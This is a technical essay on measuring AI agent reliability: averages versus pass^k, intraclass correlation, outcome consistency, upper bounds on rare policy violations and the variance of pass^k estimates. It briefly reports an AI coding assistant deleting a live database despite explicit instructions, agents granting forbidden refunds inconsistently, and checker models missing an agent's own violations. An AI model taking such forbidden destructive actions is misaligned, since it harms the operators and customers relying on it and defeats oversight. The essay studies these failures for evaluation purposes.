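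Separating models with close scores takes far more trials. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. Eighty trials per question ranked them correctly 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner while the two credible intervals overlap. This rule is cautious, and Miller's paired comparison can detect differences it would miss.

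These results are weaker evidence against pass^k than they appear. The paper is mainly about pass@k, and its competition problems involve no tools, customers or policy. More importantly, the reference ranking is itself based on average success rate, so a measure of something else will produce a different ranking even when both measures are perfectly precise. On Thinkingbox-Bench, GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by average and second by tasks passed every time, and its second place would count as an error under this test. The experiments do show that anyone who wants to know the average should calculate it directly, because the alternatives are noisier.

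### Equal averages, unequal agents

The main objection to a single average is that it can't distinguish agent A from agent B. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a GPT-4 coding agent whose scores stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%. Across the six runs, the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so it solved different tasks in different runs. In the larger coding study, DeepSWE-preview at its suggested temperature and Devstral-2 at temperature 0, both with R2E-Gym, averaged 34.4% and 35.4%, but their pass@5 scores were 52.9% and 60.3%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives a customer-facing example, an agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two.

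Supporters of the average can reply that most customers make a request only once. If 10,000 customers send requests drawn independently from the tested mix, agents A and B will each fail on about 2,000 of them. Milletarì and Kundu show that this is because a randomly chosen customer's chance of success is the mean of p over the tasks, however p varies. The standard deviation is also the same for both agents, at 40 failures, so pass^k adds nothing to this prediction.

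The reply assumes that requests are independent, but real requests can arrive in bursts. Suppose a storm grounds an airline's flights and 1,000 customers ask for the same thing. Agent A would fail about 200 of them, with a standard deviation of 13. Agent B would have an 80% chance of failing nobody and a 20% chance of failing all 1,000. The expected number of failures is 200 for both, but Agent B, the more consistent one, could cause a disaster.

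Individual customers can also try again. If an agent refuses a forbidden refund with probability 0.95, someone who asks in ten separate conversations has a 40% chance of getting it. Both this agent and one that always refuses that refund could have an average refusal rate of 0.95 across many kinds of forbidden request.

The average also doesn't show how much the operator would gain by handing a fifth of the requests to human staff. Doing so could eliminate all 2,000 of agent B's failures but only about 400 of agent A's. Differences in cost are easier to handle, because the operator can still use an average, weighting each task by how often it arises and how much a failure costs.

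The average is therefore the right figure for forecasting failures among many unrelated customers, but not for deciding which requests to automate or estimating how bad a burst could be. Those purposes require the pass rate for each task. The evaluator already has these rates, because Miller's standard error is calculated from them. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend averaging several runs and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the average.

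## The case for measuring consistency separately from success

Pass^k mixes how often an agent succeeds with how much its results vary. A pass^4 of 0.41 could come from an agent that passes each task with probability 0.8, or from one that always passes 41% of its tasks and always fails the rest. Some evaluators therefore want a separate score for consistency, meaning how closely repeated trials of the same task agree.

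*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton University, bases its argument on aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat variation as a hazard even when average performance is acceptable. The inconsistent refund agent in its example could damage an airline's reputation and lead to a lawsuit. The paper treats consistency as one of four parts of reliability. The others are robustness (to changes in wording, tools and data formats), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also list consistency as a separate dimension.

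### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a measure long used in psychology and medicine, the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + average within-task variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the correlation between the results of two trials of the same task. Agents A and B both average 0.8, but A has an ICC of 0 and B has an ICC of 1. Clinicians use the ICC to check whether a test distinguishes between patients. For agents, it measures how well a single trial separates the tasks an agent can do from those it can't.

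An invented test with five tasks and four trials of each shows the calculation.

| Task | Passes in four trials | Pass rate | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Each task's within-task variance is c/n × (1 − c/n) × 4/3, where the 4/3 corrects for the small number of trials. These variances average 0.117. The five pass rates have a variance of 0.175, so the ICC is 0.175/(0.175 + 0.117), or 0.60.

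This estimate is slightly too high because chance in the four trials also adds to the variance of the pass rates, by an expected 0.117/4, or 0.029. Subtracting that leaves a between-task variance of 0.146 and an ICC of 0.56. Mustahsan and colleagues don't make this correction.

### Results from 64 trials per question

Mustahsan and colleagues ran 64 trials per question on two question sets, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, and answering them can require web searches, calculations and many steps. The study also used 50 FRAMES questions, which require facts from several documents. Neither set involves a customer or a policy. The table compares two models with web search. The within-task variances are derived from the study's reported ICCs and between-task variances.

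| Questions | Average success rate, GPT-4o / GPT-5 | ICC, GPT-4o / GPT-5 | Within-task variance, GPT-4o / GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | 22.7% / 62.3% | 0.56 / 0.77 | 0.08 / 0.05 |
| GAIA Level 2 | 23.2% / 54.2% | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% / 44.2% | 0.30 / 0.63 | 0.04 / 0.09 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% / 77.3% | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.09 |

An ICC of at least 0.75 is good and one below 0.50 is poor, on a scale from clinical research. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too, and they interpret the Level 3 results as a large gain in both capability and consistency.

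The last column contradicts the claim about consistency. GPT-5's results on a typical Level 3 question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o failed almost everything at that level, so its results had little room to vary. The ICC rose because GPT-5 could do some of the questions, which greatly increased the variance between questions. Customers experience the variation in an agent's results on a question, but the ICC measures that variation relative to the maximum that the agent's average success rate allows. A paired comparison with a standard error can answer the separate question of whether the gain in accuracy is real.

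The estimated ICC also falls as trials accumulate. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it was 0.43 with two trials per question, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that the estimate settles after eight to 16 trials on structured tasks and after 32 or more on complex ones. Most of this decline occurs because the estimates aren't corrected for luck. For GPT-5 on Level 3 with two trials, luck alone would raise the estimate from 0.63 to 0.69, which matches the study's result. Correcting for luck can avoid most of the bias with far fewer trials, although the estimate will still be imprecise if there are few tasks.

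### Passes that did not recur

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested whether an agent's recorded results would hold up on repeated runs. They ran five agents five more times on each of 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. The share of tasks whose repeats fell into more than one category ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 84 recorded passes, 20 were on tasks with mixed results. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks, 68 of 180 recorded passes were on tasks that the same agent also failed at least once in about five runs.

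Some of this is a selection effect. On a rerun, a recorded pass can change only for the worse and a recorded failure only for the better. On Agents' Last Exam the two effects almost cancelled out, and no agent's mean score rose by more than 0.03. The benchmark's averages were therefore much more reproducible than its lists of which tasks each agent could do.

Sediqin and colleagues also repeated a larger set of 87 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found an ICC of 0.78, which counts as good on the clinical scale. But the agent passed only 24 tasks at least once, and only 12 of those every time. Of the 63 tasks it never passed, 53 stayed in the same category across all repeats, and this consistent lack of success helped keep the ICC high. The count of 12 out of 24 would be more useful than the ICC to an operator choosing which tasks to automate.

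Consistency scores can vary between experiments. In the 87-task experiment, 25.3% of tasks had mixed results. The 50 tasks in the five-agent comparison came from those 87, so about 13 of them should have had mixed results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 23 did. Chance would typically shift that number by about three tasks, so some condition may have changed between the two experiments. Sediqin and colleagues publish both figures and treat a verdict from five repeats as a sample.

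### Princeton's outcome consistency

The Princeton study measures consistency without comparing tasks with each other. For a task with c passes in n trials, the score is

outcome consistency = (2c/n − 1)²

averaged over tasks. A task scores 1 if every trial has the same result and 0 if half of them pass. Four passes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. The five tasks in the invented test average 0.65. An earlier formula, shown in a March 2026 copy of Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology*, gave zero to every task with mixed results. Readers found the mistake, and scores from before the correction are not comparable with current ones.

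The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks come from GAIA and the cleaned set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times, with the temperature at 0 where the model allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in different orders, which makes it harder to audit whether they followed a procedure.

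The table shows airline-task results for three models, taken from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tracker pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*. The scores are consistent with three runs per task rather than five (for example, 20.5% is 16 passes in 78 trials), so the last three columns can be calculated.

| Model | Average success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed every time | ICC |
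|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 | 16 to 18 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 | 7 or 8 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.62 |

The study's main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Its overall reliability score, the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

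Part of the gap on τ-bench arises because Claude 3 Haiku already had an overall reliability of 0.70, which left less room for improvement than its success rate did. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the average success rate covered 74% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, and overall reliability covered about 63%. Outcome consistency covered only 28%, and that improvement amounts to two fewer tasks with mixed results. With 26 tasks and three runs, such a small change could easily be due to chance.

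Using only a few runs also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. A task that an agent passes half the time should score 0 for consistency, but with three runs it scores 0.33 on average, because the runs sometimes agree by chance.

### Steady failure

An agent that fails every task every time has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. So does an agent that issues the same forbidden refund in every conversation. (The ICC is undefined for both, because neither kind of variance exists.)

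Claude 3 Haiku comes fairly close to this case. Of the 26 tasks, there were at least 16 that it failed in every trial and at most three that it passed in every trial, yet its outcome consistency is only 0.068 below GPT-5.5's. The tracker's broader consistency score, which also covers the agent's actions and costs, is 0.74 for Claude 3 Haiku. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google lists the same score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed 71.8% of its trials.

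Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but smaller models also fail more tasks outright, and failing a task every time raises the consistency score. Comparing consistency only on tasks that both the smaller and the larger model sometimes pass would help to separate the two explanations.

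Sediqin and colleagues' framework has the same problem. It counts a task as stable if its repeats agree with each other, even if they disagree with the recorded result. For one recorded pass by Gemini 3.6 Flash, all five repeats scored zero. The result still counted as stable and cleared the other checks on grading, shortcuts and false reports, so it became one of only 19 recorded passes that the framework classed as trustworthy. Sediqin and colleagues disclose this and give the total without it.

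Pan and colleagues define reliability as dependably performing an intended function, so an agent that consistently fails is not reliable. Their definition requires a clear account of what counts as failure, including policy violations. An agent also succeeds under this definition if it recognises that it lacks the necessary information and hands the case to a person.

### The same agent on a different mix of tasks

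Another problem with the ICC is that it depends on the mix of tasks, so it can change when the agent doesn't. Suppose an agent passes easy tasks with probability 0.9 and hard tasks with probability 0.1. The within-task variance is 0.09 for both kinds, so the agent is equally repeatable on every task. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the between-task variance is 0.16 and the ICC is 0.64. If nine tasks in ten are easy, the ICC is 0.39, and if all of them are easy, it is 0.

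An agent that passed every task with probability 0.99 would also have an ICC of 0, while agent B, which fails the same fifth of its tasks every time, has an ICC of 1. Most operators would prefer the first agent, so the ICC becomes a poor guide to which agent to deploy as scores approach perfect. Outcome consistency would give the first agent 0.96.

The two measures can also rank real agents differently. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 has higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.2 but a lower ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC may mean either that the agent is inconsistent or that the tasks vary little in difficulty, but the ICC alone doesn't show which.

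### Reporting both figures

Supporters of measuring consistency separately would still report the success rate. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy with a confidence interval, alongside the ICC and the within-task variance, and using the ICC to choose between agents with similar accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also presents its scores as a complement to accuracy. The paper acknowledges that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but notes that current agents are far from perfect and that two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

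Reporting the average next to the consistency score answers the objection about steady failure, since nobody would deploy Claude 3 Haiku after seeing its 20.5% average. But the ICC still depends on the mix of tasks. The within-task variance is better to report with the average, because each task's contribution depends only on how the agent performs on that task, and the variance can be reweighted for a different mix of tasks just as the average can.

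Reporting both figures also lets readers calculate pass^2, which is the average success rate minus the average within-task variance. Mustahsan and colleagues describe two agents that both average 73% but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. The agents' pass^2 values would be about 0.66 and 0.59, respectively. Outcome consistency can also be calculated from the first two points of the reliability curve, as 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2), if there are enough trials to ignore chance variation.

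Two agents can match on these figures and still differ in pass^k at larger values of k. Suppose one agent always passes half of its tasks and passes each of the others with probability 0.5. Another passes four fifths of its tasks with probability 0.875 each and the rest with probability 0.25 each. Both have an average success rate of 0.75, an ICC of 0.33 and an outcome consistency of 0.50. The first agent's pass^8 is 0.50 and the second's is 0.27, because only the first has any tasks that it never fails.

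## The case that a short test cannot vouch for rare failures

The measures described so far deal with outcomes common enough to appear in a few trials, but some policy violations are much rarer and still matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that in July 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire live database despite explicit instructions forbidding such changes. A short test with no violations gives an operator only a loose upper limit on the rate of such failures. Doctors and safety engineers worked out how loose this limit is long before language-model agents existed.

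### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an agent breaks its policy in a share q of conversations, and an evaluator draws N conversations independently from the same mix. The chance that all N are clean is (1 − q)^N. The evaluator finds the value of q at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^N = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate, which is 5.8% after 50 clean conversations and 0.75% after 400. Some statisticians use 2.5% instead of 5% to match the usual two-sided interval, which raises the bound to about 3.7/N. The note *single event*, on a University of York website, uses this version.

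Solving for N instead gives ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q), which is 299 conversations for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A single violation ruins such a test, so evaluators may prefer a longer one that tolerates a few. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report on driverless cars from the research organisation RAND, give the general formula. The evaluator needs the smallest N for which an agent at the target rate would produce k or fewer violations at most 5% of the time:

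sum of C(N, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(N − i), for i from 0 to k, ≤ 0.05

| Violations allowed (k) | Conversations needed to put the rate below 1% | Conversations needed to put the rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The longer tests are less likely to fail good agents. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% target, would fail the 299-conversation test 26% of the time and the 628-conversation test only 3% of the time. But the evaluator has to choose the row in advance. Someone who plans 299 conversations, sees one violation and then carries on to 473 gives the agent two chances to pass, so an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

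Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the 3/N rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), which dealt with "zero numerators", such as the record of a surgeon who has had no failures so far. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell the 1983 paper's example of a contrast dye that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused no reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's reaction rate, which is 12 times the old dye's rate. If the new dye were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the same warning to doctors who read reports of operations with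 no complications.

### Fifty tasks run eight times

The bound assumes that every conversation is a fresh draw from the mix of requests. Running each of 50 tasks eight times produces 400 conversations but samples only 50 requests. The table compares four agents that all break the policy in 1% of conversations overall but differ in how their violations are spread across requests.

| Share of requests that can trigger a violation | Chance of a violation on each of those requests | Chance of a clean test, 50 tasks run eight times | Chance of a clean test, 400 different requests |
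|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 2% | 50% | 37% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 61% | 2% |

The last agent always breaks the policy on one request in a hundred. Most sets of 50 tasks contain no such request, and repeating those tasks will never expose the problem. The correct upper bound after a clean test of this design is therefore between 0.75% and 5.8%, depending on how much the violation rate varies between tasks. A test without violations gives no information about that variation, so only the 5.8% bound, which counts tasks instead of trials, is safe for a claim about the whole population of tasks. For a claim about the 50 tested tasks alone, all 400 trials count and the bound is 0.75%, provided the trials of each task are independent.

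Recent agent tests are often smaller than this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses 130 airline conversations, from 26 tasks run five times each. For a model that never broke a rule in them, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 2.3% if all 130 conversations were independent, and 10.9% if we counted only the 26 tasks. The paper also cites an engineering standard, SIL 4, that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. Showing by testing alone that an agent meets that limit would take almost 300,000 conversations without a failure.

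### Aircraft software and driverless cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this arithmetic to aircraft control software. If the software can have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be about ten billion hours. A single copy on test would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would run for 114 years. Testing would still take too long if bugs were fixed along the way. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

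Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. They considered an observer who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will survive another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running as long again without failing. The equivalent calculation for an agent, with a uniform prior on its violation rate, gives a 50% chance that 400 clean conversations will be followed by 400 more. Littlewood and Strigini argue that better statistics can't make up for the missing evidence.

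Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to compare their death rate with that of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars' rate is no higher would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than human drivers', a developer would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same 100 cars, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer.

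The same formulas apply to conversations. Showing that the violation rate is below 1% takes 299 conversations with no violations. Estimating a rate of around 1% to within 20% of its true value takes about 9,600 conversations, and showing that an agent with a rate of 0.8% beats a benchmark of 1% takes about 12,400.

### Prior evidence

Most operators know something about an agent before testing it, and Winkler and colleagues argue that ignoring prior knowledge is a mistake. For the new dye, they chose a prior with an average risk equal to the old dye's and a 95% chance that the new dye's risk was less than five times the old dye's. With this prior, after 167 patients without a reaction, the upper 95% limit on the risk was 0.11% instead of 1.8%.

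Most of that improvement comes from the prior. Winkler and colleagues show that several priors meant to express ignorance give upper limits from near zero to 1.8% on the same data, so the choice of prior needs justification. One simple family of priors replaces the bound of 3/N with 3/(N + b), where b is roughly the number of clean conversations the earlier evidence counts as. If b is 1,000, then 299 clean conversations bound the violation rate at 0.23%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 2,000 new clean conversations instead of 3,000.

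Relying on earlier evidence assumes that it applies to the new agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and an operator who switches to a new model or rewrites the policy has the same difficulty. Even a development process with a perfect record gives limited assurance. If it has met its target on all of n earlier products, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes. Littlewood and Strigini also show that an observer who concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has a median time to failure of a million hours must have believed before the test that it had a nearly even chance of lasting that long.

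In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a system safety mailing list, one contributor argues against Kalra and Paddock that prior evidence should count. Nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so the contributor thinks the realistic question is how much the test miles add to the confidence those precautions already justify. This is a fair criticism of the 275 million miles, but the developer still has to show how much confidence the precautions deserve.

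An operator might try to build such confidence from separate safeguards. Suppose an agent breaks the policy in 1% of conversations, and a second model that checks its actions misses 1% of planted violations. Multiplying the two gives one undetected violation in 10,000 conversations, provided the checker misses the agent's own violations at the same rate as planted ones. But the agent's own violations may be the ones the checker finds hardest to spot, and the true figure could then be as high as 1%. Software engineers met this problem when they ran several independently written programs and let them vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult, so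 when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that an upper bound isn't always the cautious choice. A screening test for genetic disorders had given about 13,000 correct negative results when Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their estimate, which combined the record with expert knowledge, implied 5.3%. Similarly, an operator who used the upper bound as a checker's false-alarm rate could dismiss its first real alarm because the bound made a false alarm seem too likely.

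### Modest targets

Ordinary reliability targets, such as those for a refund agent, are much easier to test than aviation standards. Kalra and Paddock's self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles, or two months, without an injury.

Customer-service agents also have the advantage that an evaluator can run many simulated conversations at once, so whether it can run 2,995 of them depends on the budget. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can establish even very low failure rates if a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run it much faster than real time. In their example, a system that gets one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, needs 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for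 a flight controller that gets ten inputs a second.

Butler and Finelli add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The bound also assumes that the checker catches every violation. If a judge catches only one violation in 11, as the standard judge in Im's airline study did at best, 299 apparently clean conversations give an upper bound of 11% on the true violation rate, not 1%.

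The operator must also be able to tolerate the target rate, since even 0.1% means about ten violations in every 10,000 conversations. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear power guidelines that barred safety assessors from assuming that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection. A company could similarly program its refund tool to reject any payment above a fixed sum unless a person has approved it. The test would then only have to cover the smaller refunds.

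### Staged release

Evidence accumulates much faster in use than in testing. Another post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* questions Kalra and Paddock's assumption of only 100 cars, which would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover that distance in 14 years. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with regulations that change as results come in. A company can similarly start an agent with a small share of its customers and increase the share as long as it finds no policy violations.

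Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an operator with no prior evidence a 50% chance of at least one violation in each stage of a release, if each stage contains as many conversations as the test and all earlier stages combined. These violations affect real customers, so staged release suits violations that the company can reverse or pay for.

Evidence from early customers also depends on someone noticing the violations. Staff would have to read a random sample of transcripts, and finding no violations in 299 of them gives the same 1% bound as a test of that size. This evidence has one advantage over a test, which is that the requests come from real traffic, but the early customers must still resemble the later ones.

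The agent must also stay the same. When the operator rewrites an instruction after a violation, the earlier clean conversations came from a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can rule this out. Even successful fixes bring diminishing returns. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happened because testing had found the frequent faults early, leaving the rare ones.

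### Deliberately hard cases

Testers can also look for violations where they expect them, which is a better way to find faults when they can run only a few trials. Suppose an agent gives a forbidden refund in 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations, but in 1 in 20 when the customer is persistent and claims a family emergency. A tester would need 2,995 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, but only 59 of the difficult ones.

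A clean result is harder to interpret. If the agent gets through 299 difficult conversations without a violation, its violation rate on conversations of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. If they make up 2% of real traffic, that bound means they add at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall violation rate, but the test provides no bound for the other 98%.

To extend the result to ordinary conversations, the evaluator must assume that those conversations are easier in every way that matters. Mechanical engineers can often make that assumption, because a beam that holds a heavy load will hold a light one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software rarely works like this. Its failures come from specific and unexpected combinations of events, so the two regard stress testing as mainly a way to find bugs. An agent that refuses an angry customer a refund may still break the policy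 for a polite customer whose ticket combines two fare types that no tester thought to put together.

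## How uncertain pass^k is after a few trials

Ruling out rare violations takes hundreds or thousands of conversations, but most published pass^k scores are based on three to ten trials of each task. That can be enough to estimate the average success rate fairly precisely. The estimate of pass^k is much less certain, because every trial in a group of k must pass for the group to count, and one failure can make many groups fail.

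### Counting groups of trials

Suppose an agent passes six of eight trials of a task, and an evaluator wants to estimate pass^4. Eight trials contain 70 groups of four, and 15 of these groups contain only passes. The standard estimate for c passes in n trials, C(c, k)/C(n, k), is therefore 15/70, or about 0.21.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true value. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove the equivalent result for pass@k in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, and their argument also works for pass^k. If the evaluator picks any four of the eight trials in advance, the chance that all four pass is p^4. This holds for each of the 70 groups, so on average 70 × p^4 of them contain only passes, and dividing by 70 gives p^4. The overlap between groups doesn't affect this average.

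Walder and Karkhanis also show that no unbiased estimate of pass^k exists when k is larger than n, so four trials can't give one for pass^8. The average value of any estimate based on the number of passes is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and no such polynomial equals p^k for every value of p.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single test. In the *AgentWorld* example, eight passes in ten trials gave an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%, but the true value is 17% if p is 0.8. In that case, repeated tests of ten trials would give an estimate of 100% about 11% of the time, 20% about 27% of the time, 2.2% about 30% of the time, and zero the remaining 32% of the time. The estimates would average 17%, but nearly two thirds of them would be 2.2% or less.

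### The bias of the shortcut

A common shortcut is to raise the pass rate to the power k. For six passes in eight trials and k = 4, this gives 0.75^4, or 0.32, which is about 50% higher than the unbiased estimate of 0.21.

The error comes from counting the same trial more than once. *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025) describes this, for pass@k, as confusing drawing with replacement and drawing without replacement. The estimate of pass@k is too low because the same failure can fill several places in a group, and the estimate of pass^k is too high.

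The shortcut is too high on average because p^k is convex. It gets steeper as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result more than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. Suppose p is 0.75, so that pass^4 is 0.32 and the expected number of passes in eight trials is six. Seven passes give a pass rate of 0.875 and a shortcut estimate of 0.59, which is 0.27 too high. Five passes give an estimate of 0.15, which is 0.16 too low. Averaged over every possible result, the shortcut gives 0.39.

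The bias hardly matters on a single task, because chance error is much larger. In the same example, the typical error (the root of the average squared error) is 0.28 for the shortcut and 0.29 for the unbiased estimate. Averaging over many tasks reduces the chance error but not the bias. With 50 such tasks, the typical error of the average is 0.09 for the shortcut and 0.04 for the unbiased estimate.

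The bias is larger when k is close to n. An agent with p = 0.9 on every task has a pass^8 of 0.43. The shortcut gives 0.58 on average after eight trials and 0.51 after 16. Adding tasks would not reduce this bias.

Sediqin and colleagues use the shortcut on five repeats of each task. They interpret the gap between the pass rate and its kth power as ability that the agent shows in a single run but can't sustain. The shortcut overestimates pass^k, so it understates this gap. For a task with four passes in five and k = 5, the gap is 0.47 with the shortcut and 0.80 with the unbiased estimate.

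### The exact variance

Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the variance of the unbiased estimate on one task:

variance = sum of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), for r from 1 to k

The formula comes from comparing pairs of groups of k trials. Two groups that share r trials contain 2k − r different trials, so both pass with probability p^(2k − r). If they shared none, this probability would be p^(2k). The difference between these probabilities is the covariance, which measures how much the groups tend to pass or fail together. The expression in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r trials, and it is zero for overlaps that can't occur.

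A small case shows the calculation. With four trials, k = 2 and p = 0.8, there are six possible pairs of trials. Two pairs picked at random are identical with probability 1/6 and share one trial with probability 4/6. The variance is

1/6 × (0.64 − 0.41) + 4/6 × (0.51 − 0.41) = 0.107

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.33, which is large beside the true pass^2 of 0.64.

Milletarì and Kundu note that the formula is a U-statistic, an estimate that averages some calculation over every possible group of observations. They also cite two anonymous ICLR 2027 submissions on the uncertainty of pass^k after a limited number of trials, "Are agent reliability rankings real?" and "Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts".

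When k equals n, there is only one group of k trials, so the estimate is either 0 or 1 and its variance is p^k × (1 − p^k). For p = 0.9 and k = 8, the standard deviation after eight trials is 0.50, about the same as for a coin toss. Sixteen trials contain 12,870 groups of eight, and the standard deviation falls to 0.31.

Averaging over tasks reduces this uncertainty. The table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for a fixed set of 50 tasks that all have p = 0.9.

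| Trials per task | pass^1 (true value 90%) | pass^4 (true value 66%) | pass^8 (true value 43%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 |

With eight trials, pass^8 is almost five times as uncertain as the average success rate calculated from the same conversations. Doubling the number of trials to 16 reduces the margin of error for pass^8 from about 14 points to about 9. Walder and Karkhanis show that the variance of the estimate eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trials, but falls faster when n is close to k.

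This example is close to the worst case for pass^8. With eight trials, the variance of the estimate is greatest when p^8 is one half, which happens at p = 0.92. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is only 0.06, because the agent almost never passes eight times in a row. It is zero for a task that the agent always passes or always fails. A real set usually mixes all these kinds of task, so the margin for the whole set is narrower than in this example.

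### When the estimated error is zero

The formula requires the true p, which is unknown, so evaluators usually substitute the observed pass rate. For six passes in eight trials and k = 4, this gives a standard error of 0.29, which is larger than the pass^k estimate of 0.21.

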